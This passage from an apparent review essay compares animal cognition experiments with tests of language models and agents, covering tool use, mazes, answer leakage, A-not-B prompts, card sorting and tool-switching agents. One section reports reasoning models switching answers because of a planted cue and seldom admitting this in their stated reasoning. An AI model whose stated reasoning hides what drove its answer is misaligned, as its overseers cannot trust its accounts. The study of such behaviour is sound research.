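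One task in ToolDex was crushing nuts. The models saw a single picture of the scene and had to draw the path the tool should follow. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, a Google model built for robots, correctly drew a path to the mortar and pestle but left out the repeated grinding. Even a perfect path would have shown only that the model could plan the movement, because nobody carried out the plans and the models had no errors in execution to correct.

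In a separate experiment in the same study, a robot hand that copied a person's recorded movements with the pestle succeeded 7% of the time, compared with 47% for a program that adjusted the movements through trial and error. Some of that gap arises because a robot's hand differs from a human one, so the copied movements no longer fit. An agent has to discover this kind of problem by acting and can't solve it by naming the right tool.

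With good controls, a right answer can show that a model has information about what an action would do (P in the earlier notation), but not that this information guides the model's actions, because the test ends with the answer. It also doesn't show the outcome's value to the model (U), because the question supplies the goal, and a model can explain how to crush nuts even if crushed nuts are worth nothing to it.

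### The trap tube as a grid

The trap tube does require action. Wenke, Saunders and colleagues (2019), in *Reasoning and Generalization in RL*, rebuilt it as a 12-by-12 grid for reinforcement-learning agents. Food sits in a tube with a trap on one side and an exit on the other, and the agent has 50 steps to grasp a tool and use it to get the food.

They then altered the task in three ways, to see what an agent had learned:

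- *Perceptual* changes move, turn or resize the parts. An agent that has memorized a sequence of moves should fail.
- *Structural* changes give the parts new colors. An agent that has learned to grab whatever has a certain color should fail.
- *Symbolic* changes make the tool look like another part, such as the trap. The agent has to find out what the object does regardless of how it looks.

An agent trained on one fixed layout solved it in all five training runs, after about 102,000 attempts on average. It then failed every altered version except those that happened to match the original. Some of the rooks described earlier coped with a rearranged tube within a few trials.

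Training on varied layouts helped only a little. An agent trained on all three changes at once solved 24% of tasks that combined them. It solved 40% when only the tool's appearance was swapped, 2% when only the layout changed and none when only the colors changed. Wenke and colleagues used a ranking from animal research in which symbolic changes require the most abstract understanding, but their agent did best on those. The ranking may not apply to a grid, where swapping the tool's appearance can leave the moves that solve the task unchanged.

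### First choices and later attempts

A puzzle game makes it easier to separate what a player knows at the start from what it learns by trying. *Rapid trial-and-error learning with simulation supports flexible tool use and physical reasoning* (Allen, Smith and Tenenbaum, 2019) presents the Virtual Tools game, in which the player has to get a red object into a green area. The player picks one of three oddly shaped tools and places it in the scene. The software turns on gravity and collisions only after the player places the tool, and the player then watches what happens. After a failure, the player can reset the scene and try again.

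The first placement comes before any feedback, so it reflects what the player already knows or can imagine. Later placements show whether the player learns from mistakes. Allen and colleagues gave 94 people 14 levels each, and the players solved 81% of the levels, in an average of 4.5 attempts. Six levels came in two slightly different versions. In four of these pairs, people's first placements differed between versions, so they had evidently taken the difference into account before seeing any result.

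To explain this behavior, Allen and colleagues wrote a program with three parts. It proposes placing a tool above or below an object that can move, imagines the result by running a slightly inaccurate physics simulation four times, and shifts its later proposals toward whatever worked best. It scores each imagined result as

1 − (closest distance to the goal with the tool) / (closest distance without it),

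averaged over the four simulations. If the red ball would come no closer than 10 units on its own and the tool brings it within 2, the score is 0.8. When a placement scores well enough, or after five proposals, the program tries its best idea in the actual game and learns from that result too.

The program needed about as many attempts as people did, and removing any one of its parts made it match them less well. But on ten new levels with 50 other players, removing the part that learns from results made no reliable difference. So there is stronger evidence that people solve these puzzles by imagining outcomes than that they learn from outcomes the way the program does. A reinforcement-learning program that had trained on 4,500 other levels, but had no simulation for predicting outcomes, did barely better than chance.

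*Benchmarks for Physical Reasoning AI* (2023) noted that machine-learning researchers had not yet proposed a solution to the game. None of the studies described here reports how a language or vision-language model performs on the game, the trap tube, string pulling or the water-displacement task. The closest evidence comes from the improvised-tool questions, in which a model gets no feedback on whether its choice would have worked.

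The Virtual Tools game could fill much of this gap. An experimenter could show a model a level, ask which tool would work and where to place it, and then let the model play the level. If the model named a good placement but chose a different one when playing, its knowledge would not be guiding its action. If its first placement failed and later ones came closer to solving the level, it would be using feedback. The levels would have to be new, because the originals and people's solutions to them are public.

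## How a text version can give away the solution

To turn an animal experiment into text, someone has to describe a scene that an animal would have had to see, explore or remember. The description can easily contain the solution. This is called leakage: information in a task's wording, layout or published history that lets a model succeed without the ability under test. It happens in three ways:

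- The wording names the useful object or the obstacle. A model that reads "a long stick lies nearby" doesn't have to pick out the stick from everything else in the room.
- The layout shows what the animal could not see. A rat sees the corridor it is in, while a map shows the model every corridor at once.
- The training text contains the experiment and its usual result, so the model can repeat an answer it has read.

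### Clever Hans and the people who knew the answer

The horse Clever Hans, who answered questions by tapping his foot, is the classic case of a cue that nobody noticed. In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes asking him to read numbers from cards. Hans tapped the correct number in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew it, but in 8% of 49 trials when nobody present did. In another test, two people each whispered a number in his ear, so only Hans had heard both. He gave the correct sum in 3 of 31 trials, compared with 29 of 31 when the experimenters repeated the test knowing the answers.

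Pfungst noticed that questioners unintentionally bent slightly forward after asking a question, and Hans then began to tap. When the taps reached the right number, the questioner's head jerked up a little and Hans stopped. Hans's keeper may also have given cues. When the questioner wasn't supposed to know the answers, Hans named the correct weekday for 4 of 14 dates, but the keeper was present and knew the answers.

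The person who writes the text version of an animal test knows which object matters and where the way out is. This can influence what they mention, much as questioners who knew the answer unintentionally gave cues to the horse Clever Hans.

### One barrier in three versions

Suppose a dog faces a bowl of food behind a transparent panel that it can walk around on the left. An experimenter could present this to a language model as a story: "You are hungry. There is food in front of you, behind a clear panel. The panel ends a few steps to your left." The words "clear panel" reveal that something solid is in the way, and the last sentence gives the route around it. A dog would have to notice both. A model that answers "walk around the left end" may only be using what the story states, or it may be drawing on descriptions of detour experiments in its training data.

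The experimenter could draw a map instead, with A for the agent, F for the food and a row of equals signs for the panel:

```
# # # # # # #
# . . F . . #
# . = = = = #
# . . A . . #
# # # # # # #
```

The map shows the opening from above before the agent has moved, so a simple program can find the route by breadth-first search even though the map doesn't state it. The program marks every open square one move from A, then every open square two moves away, and so on until it reaches F after six moves. It would do the same if the panel were opaque. The map therefore loses the contrast between transparent and opaque barriers that the cylinder task depends on, because the agent doesn't see food that could draw it into the wall.

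In a first-person version, the software reports only what lies ahead, such as "food, two steps away". When the model tries to move forward, the software reports that its position hasn't changed. The model then has to infer that something is blocking it, turn away from the food and look for a way around. This version is closest to the original task, although a model may still recognize the puzzle. It may be harder than the original, since a dog can often see reflections or smudges on a transparent panel.

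Some studies give a model much more than a first-person view. In *Who Takes the Lead?* (2026), a model and a person worked together on a maze. The person saw only the area around their position, while the model received a complete list of which squares connect. This setup suits a study of cooperation, but it would be a poor way to compare how well the two navigate.

A format can also help the model without adding information. In *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026), the source of the SpatialBench mazes described earlier, Li, Zhu and colleagues gave models mazes as character grids or as lists of connections. Both formats showed the whole maze, but with the list, the model didn't have to work out which squares were neighbors.

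### A hidden platform printed on the map

CheeseBench's water maze is a documented case of a layout that gives away the goal. In the original test, an experimenter puts a rat in a round pool of cloudy water with an escape platform 1.5 centimeters below the surface. The platform covers 1 to 2 percent of the pool's area, and nothing near it marks its location, as Morris (2008) explains in *Morris water maze*. The rat starts from different points and has to learn the location from features of the surrounding room. To test the rat's memory, the experimenter removes the platform and lets the rat swim for a minute. A well-trained rat repeatedly crosses the spot where the platform was.

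Researchers also use a version with a visible platform, such as one that sticks out of the water and carries a flag. The review *Characterizing cognitive aging of spatial and contextual memory in animal models* describes this version as a check for problems with the senses, movement or motivation. Its demands on memory are very different from those of the hidden-platform version. *Aniracetam Does Not Alter Cognitive and Affective Behavior in Adult C57BL/6J Mice* recounts Morris's 1982 experiment, in which rats without a hippocampus, a brain region important for spatial memory, did badly at finding the hidden platform but had no difficulty with a visible one.

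CheeseBench prints the hidden platform as a symbol in the grid. Bugaud wrote a program that reads the grid and searches for a path to any goal marker in it. The program succeeded on 100% of water-maze trials. The text version is therefore closer to the visible-platform test, which rats can pass without remembering a place.

Bugaud acknowledges that the program's score reflects reading a symbol rather than spatial search, but argues that a language model would still need spatial learning to use the symbol. This is plausible for the first trial, because the instructions don't explain what the symbol means. After one reward, however, the rule "go to that symbol" is enough, wherever the platform is. A model might even guess this rule at the start, because CheeseBench's drawings mark goals with a G, as maze puzzles often do.

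By contrast, the reinforcement-learning program that failed every spatial maze could plan a path only to a goal it had already found. Part of the difference may come from how the program stored what it saw, but the comparison suggests that the symbol helps a great deal. The star maze also replaces a hidden goal with a visible marker. Together these two tasks make up two-ninths of a model's overall score, more than enough to explain the best model's small lead over the rodent estimate.

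CheeseBench's partial and first-person views could hide the platform until the agent turns toward it or comes near. But the overall score uses a model's best view on each task, so it still includes full-map results wherever the model does best with the full map.

Language models solve mazes much as a search program does. In *From Pixels to BFS*, Rodríguez Salgado (2026) gave models pictures of mazes and read samples of their reasoning. The models typically copied the picture into a text grid and then worked through possible paths step by step. They went back to this method even when told not to build a grid or search it.

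### When the model has read about the experiment

Hiding the platform wouldn't help if a model already knew from its training text what usually happens in the experiment. Schulz and Scheuber propose a way to check for this, which they call a forecast. Models that take no part in the experiment read the same input as the model under test and predict the result. The procedure has four main steps:

1. The researcher decides what to measure and how close a prediction must be to count as a match.
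2. At least two models from other developers make predictions under several wordings. They predict how a person would respond to the input and, separately, how a language model would. If possible, one of them finished training before the study appeared.
3. The researcher asks each forecasting model whether it knows the study.
4. The researcher runs the experiment repeatedly, to learn how much the results vary by chance, and compares them with the predictions.

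The forecasting models have to come from other developers because a copy of the tested model has the same weights. If the copy predicted correctly, it might just be giving the same answer to a differently worded question.

If the forecasts predict both the direction and the size of an effect, the experiment can't distinguish a real change of state from a continuation of familiar text. A model that had the state would give the same answers, so this doesn't show that the state is absent. A result that the forecasts miss and that recurs across repeated runs is worth investigating inside the model, but it doesn't prove that the state exists.

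Schulz and Scheuber made such a forecast when they used Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B to predict GPT-4's anxiety scores, as described earlier. All three models reported no knowledge of the study. Their predictions matched the overall rise and fall of the scores but not the scores for each text.

Two results were not forecast. In the original study, anxiety scores also fell after the model read a vacuum-cleaner manual, which was meant to be neutral. That fall did not reappear when Schulz and Scheuber repeated the experiment on four newer models. Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores fell further after the relaxation texts than any forecast, and this held up in repeated runs. Schulz and Scheuber treat this larger fall as a starting point for studying the model's internals, not as evidence that the model had been anxious.

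This method can miss a study that a model has learned from but can't recall when asked. A correct forecast is also harder to interpret for a detour task than for an anxiety questionnaire, because the forecasting model may solve the detour itself and predict that the agent will go around the panel. Forecasts would be more useful for details that published descriptions rarely include, such as how many times the agent bumps into the panel before turning away.

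If the behavior comes from further training, there is no single input to show a forecasting model, so Schulz and Scheuber propose a "told copy". Suppose a developer trains a model on thousands of barrier tasks, and the model then goes around barriers of a new shape. The told copy is the model as it was before that training. It reads the training examples, or a written account of them, and then faces the same new barriers. If it does as well as the trained model, the result can't be distinguished from the effect of reading a description. If it does worse, training added something that the description didn't.

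The second conclusion holds only if the told copy can use a similar description on another task. Otherwise it may have failed because it couldn't use so much text. Even then, reading about an experience and training on it can affect a model differently for other reasons, so a told copy gives weaker evidence than an incorrect forecast. Schulz and Scheuber reviewed 43 published studies that describe machines in psychiatric terms or induce similar states in them, and found that none had used either test on a model trained on text.

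### Remedies and their limits

The easiest check is to run a baseline that has access only to the suspected shortcut, such as a search program for a map, or a model that gets the question without the picture for a picture test. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) reports that such a model passed 67 of 522 tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 4 on all three. Most of its successes were lucky guesses between two options. But when asked what had created a muddy channel that rescue workers were clearing, the model correctly guessed a flash flood or mudflow. The repeated attempts helped distinguish luck from questions whose wording gave away the answer.

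Answer options can also contain clues. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) found that models could appear to do much better at counting blocks when given answer options, even without a picture of the blocks. *CausalSpatial* (2026) tested for this by giving models only the answer options. The models chose "Not Sure" in most cases and scored below chance, which the study takes to rule out a shortcut. But the options could still contain clues that the models didn't use when they declined to guess.

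Another remedy is to rename objects, such as calling the clear panel a "blick", so that the model has to discover that the panel is solid. The text mazes in *Lost in the Grid* (2026) instead include a legend that identifies each symbol and a rule that players can't walk through walls. That is reasonable in a test of planning, but it would give away the answer in a test of discovery. Even if the panel is renamed, a solid row of symbols in the layout still looks like a wall.

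Unfamiliar names can also confuse a model for unrelated reasons. A useful control is to put the blick to one side, where it doesn't block the food. If the model still can't reach the food, the new word may be the cause. The choice of symbols matters too. In *Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?*, Ramakrishnan, Wijmans and colleagues (2024) chose map characters that every tested model would read as separate units, so that none would read several squares as one.

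The experimenter could also change the physical rules, for example by letting the agent walk through the panel but not through the gap. A model that follows the textbook solution would go to the gap and get stuck, as would a search program that assumes panels are solid. This first failure reveals little, since a dog would also expect to walk through an open gap. The important results are whether the model then tries the panel and whether it goes straight through the next panel.

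An experimenter can keep the layout from giving away the answer by showing the agent only its immediate surroundings. Ramakrishnan and colleagues did this with navigation tasks based on animal experiments. They presented each task as a first-person picture, as a small map of the 2.5-by-2.5-meter area around the agent, or as the same map in text. In one task, the model first saw a route with detours and then had to find a shortcut, so it needed to remember places no longer in view. The models they tested did poorly, but those models date from 2024.

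Animal researchers also try to remove unintended cues. In *PacMouse*, a mouse makes all its decisions at one junction with four arms. Whenever it enters an arm, the software updates its position in a virtual network and opens the gates for that position. The mouse can't navigate by landmarks or by tracking its own movements, because it is always at the same junction. A text version could do the same by listing only the open exits.

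Schulz and Scheuber recommend checking that new or paraphrased questions give the same result as the published ones, which protects against memorized answers. However, a new barrier task usually has the same solution as the old ones, going around the barrier, so changing the physical rules is a better test of whether a model is relying on that strategy.

### When removing a cue makes the test unfair

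An experimenter who removes too much may leave the model with less information than the animal had. After removing the platform symbol from CheeseBench's water maze, an experimenter would need to give the model landmarks around the pool, a platform that stays in place between trials and some record of earlier trials. Without these, the model could only search at random, while a rat can use the door, the shelves and the posters on the walls. Bugaud lists landmarks among the features that CheeseBench preserves, so an experimenter could remove the symbol and still leave some of the information a rat relies on. Comparing a model's results with the platform visible and hidden would then show whether it fails because it can't remember the platform's location or because it can't operate the controls.

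Bugaud notes that the text version of the radial-arm maze has no odor trails. A rat that can smell where it has been doesn't have to remember, so the text version may demand more memory than the original.

Replacing text with pictures can unintentionally hide information. When Rodríguez Salgado gave models a correct text grid instead of a picture of the maze, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 80% of mazes rather than 6%, and Claude Opus 4.7 solved 90% rather than 31%. *Lost in the Grid* attributes most of the drop in performance with pictures to difficulty working out which grid square each part of the picture belongs to. An experimenter who switched to pictures to prevent leakage could easily mistake this difficulty for poor planning.

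Equipment can mislead an animal as well. Voudouris and colleagues describe early tests in which an experimenter used a container to carry a reward behind a screen, left the reward there and showed the dog the empty container. The dogs often failed to find the reward, and researchers concluded that dogs couldn't keep track of hidden objects. Later work showed that the container had distracted them.

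Pfungst faced both problems when he fitted Clever Hans with blinders. The first pair was too small, and in many trials he couldn't tell whether Hans had seen the questioner. Hans was right in 72% of those uncertain trials, so anyone who counted them as "not seen" would have concluded that he didn't need to see the questioner. Larger blinders blocked his view, but Hans strained to see around them and tore at his ropes, so distress might have explained his mistakes. Pfungst could reject this explanation because Hans, wearing the same blinders, was right in 89% of trials when the questioner stepped into view and only 6% when he couldn't see the questioner.

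The first-person barrier task needs a similar control. The experimenter could remove the panel but keep the same view and commands. A model that still can't reach the food has a problem with the interface. If it succeeds without the panel and fails with it, the experimenter could add a line reporting a faint reflection ahead. This gives the model a cue that a dog might see, but doesn't reveal the way around the panel.

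## Experiments that change the rules partway

Remembering the textbook answer to a test helps a model less when the experimenter changes the rules partway through. The outcome keeps its value, but the action that used to produce it stops working, so the agent has to find a different action.

### The A-not-B error as a list of questions

An infant who makes the A-not-B error searches where it found the toy before. Han, Song and colleagues (2024) turned this into a multiple-choice test in *In-Context Learning May Not Elicit Trustworthy Reasoning*. They gave a model a series of solved two-option questions, then a final question to answer. In the A-not-B version, the right answer was A in every example and B in the final question. They compared this with ordinary examples, using 100 questions from each of four datasets. The table shows how two small models did on the MathQA set of math problems.

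| Number of examples | Llama3-8b, ordinary | Llama3-8b, A-not-B | Qwen1.5-7b, ordinary | Qwen1.5-7b, A-not-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 62% | 22% | 64% | 88% |
| 5 | 42% | 14% | 72% | 90% |
| 10 | 32% | 8% | 76% | 92% |
| 25 | 36% | 6% | 86% | 92% |

With 25 examples, Llama3-8b fell from 36% to 6%. Han and colleagues report this as an 83.3% drop, because the model lost 30 of its 36 percentage points.

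The 36% baseline is a problem because guessing between two options gives 50%. The larger Llama3-70b also scored only 28 to 36% on the ordinary math questions. On another dataset it scored 32% with three examples and 76% with five, which is hard to explain as a sudden gain in reasoning. The models may have favored one letter, or replied in a form that the scoring program marked wrong. Either way, a baseline below 50% doesn't show that the model knew the answers and then failed to use them.

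A less dramatic result is better evidence. On common-sense questions, the same 25 examples took Llama3-8b from 92% to 62%. This is also a loss of 30 points, but here the model could clearly answer most of the questions when the examples had no misleading pattern. (All 128 scores in the main results are even numbers, which suggests that each rests on 50 questions rather than 100. Chance alone could easily move a score near 50% by seven points, but a drop of 30 is much larger than that.)

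Qwen1.5-7b improved from 86% to 92% when the examples should have misled it. Han and colleagues attribute this to a bias toward the letter B. When they relabeled the options C and D, the model's accuracy fell by about a third with 25 examples, and with E and F it fell by 41%. They report fixing the final answer at B only for the A-not-B version, so a model biased toward B could score higher on that version. A five-option test avoids this problem because its final answer was E in both conditions. Each of the five letters was the answer to 16 of the ordinary examples, while the misleading set had 20 each for A to D and none for E. Both Llama3 models still did much worse with the misleading set.

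### Failed inhibition or a reasonable guess?

Han and colleagues conclude that the models have weak inhibitory control, comparable to an infant's. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026), a survey with two authors from the same team, still cites the result that way. But a person who saw 25 A answers in a row might sensibly expect another A, since random placement would produce such a run in only about one in 34 million lists.

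A standard formula for this kind of prediction, Laplace's rule of succession, starts with no view about how often A is right. After *n* examples that are all A, it puts the chance that the next answer is A at

(*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2) = 26/27 ≈ 96%

when *n* is 25. Suppose the model also works through the problem and gets B, by a method that is right 80% of the time. The pattern favors A by 26 to 1 and the working favors B by 4 to 1, so together they favor A by 6.5 to 1. The model should choose B only if its own working is more than 96% reliable.

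An infant has just watched the toy go under B, whereas Llama3-8b had to work out the answer, and on the math questions it apparently couldn't. When Han and colleagues asked it to explain its reasoning and gave it no examples, it scored 48%, about the same as guessing. On science questions, which it could usually answer, 25 misleading examples lowered its score only from 96% to 90%. That fits a model that relies on the pattern when it is unsure, but it also fits weak inhibition, since stronger knowledge might override the tendency to answer A.

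An experimenter could separate these explanations by telling the model that the order of the options is random. The pattern would then carry no information about the final question, and a model that still chose A would be making a mistake closer to an infant's. An experimenter could also state the rule and make a familiar response conflict with it. Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did this with 54 open-weight models in *CogBattery*. The models' accuracy fell from 93% to 56% when a color word conflicted with the color they had to report, while people's fell only from 98% to 93%.

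Han and colleagues' human comparison doesn't help much because it involved only two groups of two mathematics students, and they solved the example problems themselves instead of reading the answers.

The models tested with A-not-B prompts date from 2024 or earlier, and none of the studies described here repeats those prompts on a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Chua and Evans (2025) ran the nearest equivalent in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* They gave models easy questions with a black square beside each correct answer, then a harder question with the square beside an option the model would not otherwise have chosen. DeepSeek-R1 switched to the marked option in 12.9% of cases, and two other reasoning models did so in 15.8% and 21.6%. A neutral change of wording altered only 1 to 4% of answers, so the square did influence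 the models. Non-reasoning models switched in 14 to 44% of cases, and the study found no consistent difference between them and the reasoning models.

In one case, Google's reasoning model calculated a different answer but concluded that the user "wants me to follow the format of the examples". This looks like a deliberate choice to follow an apparent instruction rather than a failure to hold back a habit. But the three reasoning models acknowledged the square's influence in only 17 to 35% of the cases where they switched, so their reasoning doesn't show why they switched in the rest.

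### Sorting cards by a rule that changes

The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which psychologists have used on people since the 1940s, gives players a chance to recover after learning that they were wrong. A single misleading question can't show whether a model would do the same. In the test, the player matches each card to one of four others by color, shape or number, and learns only whether the match was correct. After a run of correct matches, the matching rule changes without warning.

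A model's score on a rule-change test can depend heavily on whether it reasons step by step before answering. In *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility*, Hao, Alexandre and Yu (2025) gave three models 64 cards each to match and changed the rule after every ten correct matches in a row. Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed an average of 0.5 runs of ten when it had to answer at once and 5.0 when it reasoned step by step, while 30 people averaged 4.73. The difference was similar for the other two models. All three still did well with reasoning and badly without it when the researchers replaced the cards with alien planets, so the models probably didn't depend on recognizing the original test.

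Researchers usually count an error as perseverative if it follows the previous rule. A low count can be misleading, because a model that hasn't learned a rule can't persist in following it. Gemini 1.5 Pro made only 1.7 perseverative errors when it answered immediately from pictures, but it also made 40 other errors and had hardly learned any rule.

Even a player who adapts perfectly will make some perseverative errors. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared five models with 120 people. Four models, including the reasoning model o4-mini, made more correct matches than people did, and DeepSeek-R1 did about as well as people. The four models that outperformed people made more perseverative errors than other errors, while people did the opposite. Simple arithmetic suggests that this pattern isn't a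 sign of rigidity. Suppose each of the three rules would match every card differently. After an unannounced change, a perfect player follows the old rule once, because it has no other way to find out about the change. It then has two rules left to try and picks the wrong one half the time. On average, it makes one perseverative error and half an error of the other kind per change. A player whose errors are mostly perseverative may therefore simply be making few careless ones.

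By 2026, the best models did well even on a harder form of this test. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, tested ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. On text versions, the top models matched or exceeded the range of 11 human participants. The weaker models had trouble with pictures, but most of their errors came after they had found the right rule. They stopped following it or went back to one that feedback had already ruled out, so they may have more trouble keeping to a new rule than abandoning an old one. Notes that restated the current guess and the feedback seemed to help, though the gain could be chance.

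### When the better option changes places

In card sorting, a wrong match always means the player is using the wrong rule. In reversal learning, the player chooses between two options that give a reward only some of the time. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, set one option to give a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, then swapped the two probabilities after 50 choices. A single unrewarded choice is weak evidence of a swap, so a sensible player should keep choosing the option that had been better for a few trials before switching.

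They tested Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 that other researchers had trained further on people's choices in 160 experiments. Centaur was better than the original Llama 3.1-70B at predicting the next choice of a simulated player that learns from reward. But when the models made their own choices, Centaur switched less clearly than the original after the swap. In some runs it kept choosing the same option to the end, and in others it moved between the two options almost at random. Averaging all the runs would make these two failures look like one weak tendency to switch.

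Accurately predicting people's choices is weak evidence of adaptation because people mostly repeat their last choice. If a player picks the left option 50 times and then the right option 50 times, a program that always predicts a repeat will be wrong only once after the first choice, but the same program would never switch if it were making the choices itself.

When the rules change in a regular pattern, a player who notices it can switch before making a mistake. In one task from *Reflection-Bench* (2024), the rewarding option changed sides in a fixed pattern. Every model tested missed the pattern and kept making the same mistakes over 20 blocks of trials. Those models are now old, and the instructions mentioned one rewarding option without stating that it could move.

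### When a tool stops working without warning

*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) applies this kind of test to ordinary office work. Over 90 turns, an agent handles requests to find a meeting time and draft an email about it. It has three groups of five tools for looking up free times. The tools have different names but do the same job, and only one group works at a time, so calls to the others fail. When a different group starts working, the tool descriptions stay the same and the agent isn't told.

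Call the groups A, B and C, in the order in which they first work. Group A works for the first 15 turns and B for the next 25. Ye then saves the session and continues it in three ways:

- A works again (a reversal).
- C works for the first time (a novel shift).
- B keeps working (the no-shift control).

After another 25 turns, each of these sessions splits into three again, which gives nine endings. The branches share a history up to the split, so a difference between them is much easier to attribute to the change than a difference between separate sessions.

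Ye uses two main measures. The *target share* is the fraction of lookup calls that go to the working group. The *completion rate* is the fraction of turns in which the agent calls at least one working lookup tool, uses the supporting tools the request needs, and avoids forbidden actions such as sending the email. Extra calls to failing tools don't count against completion. An agent that calls one tool from each group on every turn can therefore complete every turn with a target share of only 1/3.

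To score a whole session, Ye multiplies the target shares from the periods after each change:

accuracy = *s*₁ × *s*₂ × … × *s*ₖ.

Two periods with a share of 0.52 each give a score of 0.52 × 0.52 ≈ 0.27, which is GPT-5.5's reported accuracy after one reversal. A third period at the same share would lower the score to 0.14, even though the agent would be behaving no worse. The score is therefore useful only for comparing sessions with the same number of rule changes.

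The table compares the first novel shift with its no-shift control, averaged over 16 runs per model.

| Model | Target share, no shift | Target share, novel shift | Completion, no shift | Completion, novel shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 98% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.86 | 0.40 | 94% | 66% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 100% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.70 | 0.23 | 80% | 39% |

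GPT-5.5 completed the most turns after the novel shift, but its target share was only 0.25. It called tools from all three groups on 51% of turns and left out the working group on only 13%. The shift does not explain the whole gap between 0.25 and a perfect share, because GPT-5.5 sent barely half its calls to the working group in the control, where nothing changed.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro had a higher target share but completed fewer turns. It tended to settle on one group, which worked well if that group was the right one. In 12 of its 16 runs, it sent at least 80% of its calls to B just before the change. When it missed the new group in those runs, it always went back to B, which is perseveration in the usual sense because the agent had settled on B first.

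Other failures occur when the agent can write much the same draft without the working group of tools. In one session, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had used only group A since the start, despite both changes. On the turn when group C began to work, the model tried two tools from A, noted "All failed", and drafted an email proposing 1:30 PM in Room 2A, using a time from a supporting tool that compares time zones. In another session, the same model found the working group on the same request and proposed the same time and room. The first session failed Ye's completion test, but the user would have received much the same draft. An agent whose only goal is the draft has little reason to look for a better group of tools here. A fairer test would make the working group the only source of a usable time.

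### Is calling every tool rigid or sensible?

Ye suggests that GPT-5.5 keeps calling alternatives because it is still uncertain which tools work. This could be sensible, since an agent that has seen a reliable tool fail has reason to keep a backup. GPT-5.5 also varied its calls, using the same combination of groups throughout a period only 9% of the time, compared with 50 to 66% for the other three models. It had settled on B before the novel shift in only 2 of its 16 runs, so in most runs it had no firm habit to give up.

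The wording of the tool descriptions also affects this behavior. In a cloud-storage version with five groups, Ye described the groups either as parts of one service, all needed for a full picture, or as rival providers that could each do the whole job. GPT-5.5 called all five groups per turn under the first description and about one under the second. Calling all five was reasonable under the first description, but the agent had no such reason to call everything in the scheduling task, and the harness's standard instructions included a request to be efficient.

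An agent could also produce similar scheduling results without carrying over what it learned from one turn to the next. If it started each turn with A, moved on to B if A failed, and then tried C, it would complete every turn. Its target share would be 1 when A works, 1/2 when B works and 1/3 when C works. Claude Opus 4.8, which Ye tested in six additional runs, had shares of 0.97, 0.45 and 0.34. GPT-5.5 had shares of 0.82, 0.46 and 0.39 in a small test with a different harness, but its share of 0.52 after a return to A in the main experiment fits this explanation less well.

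The order of the calls would help tell these explanations apart. An agent that calls the working tool first and then checks others is hedging, while one that starts every turn with a failed tool is repeating an old response and then correcting it. Both patterns produce the same target share and completion rate. Ye describes only three sessions call by call, all from DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiMo-V2.5, so they don't show which explanation fits GPT-5.5.

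The two habits also use the same number of lookup calls, and both are wasteful. Over the 25 turns after a novel shift, an agent that sticks with whatever last worked needs at most 27 calls, with three on the first turn and one on each of the others. Calling all three groups every time takes 75. The extra calls do no harm in this test, but in a real office they would take time and could exceed limits on how often an agent may use a service.

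Unclear feedback doesn't seem to be the main reason for the low scores. Ye replaced the bare failure notice with a message that the tool was temporarily unavailable. GPT-5.5 then called all three groups less often, but its accuracy over three changes only went from 0.06 to 0.05. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's accuracy also barely changed. These comparisons include only four or five sessions per model with the new message.

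Direct advice had a much larger effect on some models. In an added prompt, Ye told the agent to reuse the tool that had just succeeded, switch groups as soon as one failed, and avoid mixing groups in the same turn.

| Model | Accuracy, standard prompt | Accuracy, added advice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.25 | 0.32 |

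An agent needs a target share of about 0.93 to 0.95 in each period to reach 0.86 over two or three changes. GPT-5.5 can therefore recognize a failure, find the working group and stay with it, so inability doesn't explain its earlier scattered calls. But the advice supplies the whole strategy, and the ban on mixing groups directly raises the score that Ye measures. The result shows that GPT-5.5 can follow a good policy for changing conditions, but it doesn't show that the model would work one out by itself.

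The two weaker models barely improved with the advice. After novel shifts, MiMo-V2.5 left out the group of working tools on 44% of turns with the advice, compared with 34% without it. In one session without the advice, it noted that individual tools were failing but kept trying others from the same two groups and never called one from the third.

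## Choice experiments on waiting

A single choice between dated rewards, such as $60 today or $100 in two months, measures delay discounting, the fall in a reward's present value as the delay grows. It doesn't measure delay of gratification, because an agent that chooses the $100 can't change its mind during the wait, whereas a child in the marshmallow test can. Most of the language-model studies described here use the single choice, which takes only one question and one answer.

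### How delay reduces value

Psychologists often describe discounting with a hyperbolic formula,

V = A / (1 + kD),

where A is the amount, D is the delay and k is how steeply the person discounts. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, cite a k of about 0.013 per day for ordinary adults choosing between sums of money. At that rate, $100 in 60 days is worth 100 / (1 + 0.013 × 60) ≈ $56 today, so the person takes the $60.

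Adding 180 days to both delays makes the $60 worth about $18 and the $100 about $24, so the same person now prefers the $100. Six months ahead, the person plans to wait for the $100, but they take the $60 when it becomes available. This is called a preference reversal. Reversals don't occur if every extra day cuts value by the same percentage, because adding 180 days then shrinks both values by the same factor. With hyperbolic discounting, a choice made in advance is a poor predictor of whether someone will wait.

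### What models choose when asked once

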